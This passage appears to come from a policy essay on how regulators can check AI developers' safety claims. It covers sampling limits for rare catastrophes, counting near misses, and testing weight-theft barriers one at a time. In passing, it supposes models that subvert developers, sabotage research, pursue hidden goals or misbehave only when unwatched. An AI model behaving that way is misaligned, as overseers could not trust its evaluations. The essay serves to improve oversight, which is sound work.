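| No model tried to subvert its developers during internal use | Reread a random sample of transcripts | Mix in staged transcripts of misbehaviour | A later search of the records finds an attempt |
| Executives had good reason to approve the release | Ask a second panel, which may simply have different standards | Give reviewers an invented case with a known flaw | An incident that the files had warned of |
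| The model will not sabotage research next year | Impossible, since nothing has happened yet | Train a contained model to pursue a harmless hidden goal | Sabotage, though its absence shows little |

The first three claims concern facts that someone can look up or retest, so the regulator can measure reviewers much better on these than on the last two.

### Failures too rare to sample

Sampling works badly for the rare disasters that a regulator most wants to prevent. To be 95% confident that a model does something catastrophic no more than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. A developer could perhaps run that many trials for short questions, but not for tasks that take an agent several days. The trials would also have to resemble real use closely, because a model that fails only when nothing suggests it is being watched could pass three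 million obvious tests.

Regulators would do no better by waiting for outcomes. A developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, while a much safer developer, with a yearly chance of one in 10,000, has a 99.9% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence about which kind of developer it is. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 1%, the regulator would need about 300 years without a catastrophe from one developer, or 60 years each from five similar developers.

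A random sample of 20 claims would also probably miss a single false security claim that could let a thief steal the model's weights. The regulator should therefore always check the few claims that would be catastrophic if false, and randomly sample only the rest.

Near misses happen more often than disasters, so the regulator can count them. If roughly one near miss in 100 turns into a catastrophe, a developer with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe should have about one near miss a year, which the regulator could notice quickly. But nobody knows this ratio for AI, it may change as models improve, and the count depends on how hard the developer looks for near misses.

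The regulator can also break a rare failure into parts that are common enough to test. Suppose a thief would have to get past three barriers to steal the weights, and each stops 99% of attempts. If the barriers fail independently, a theft succeeds once in a million attempts. Testers can check each barrier with about 300 trials, so they need about 900 in total instead of three million. But if one administrator's account can switch off all three barriers, an attacker only needs to take over that account, and the testers could get 900 clean results without ever trying that attack.
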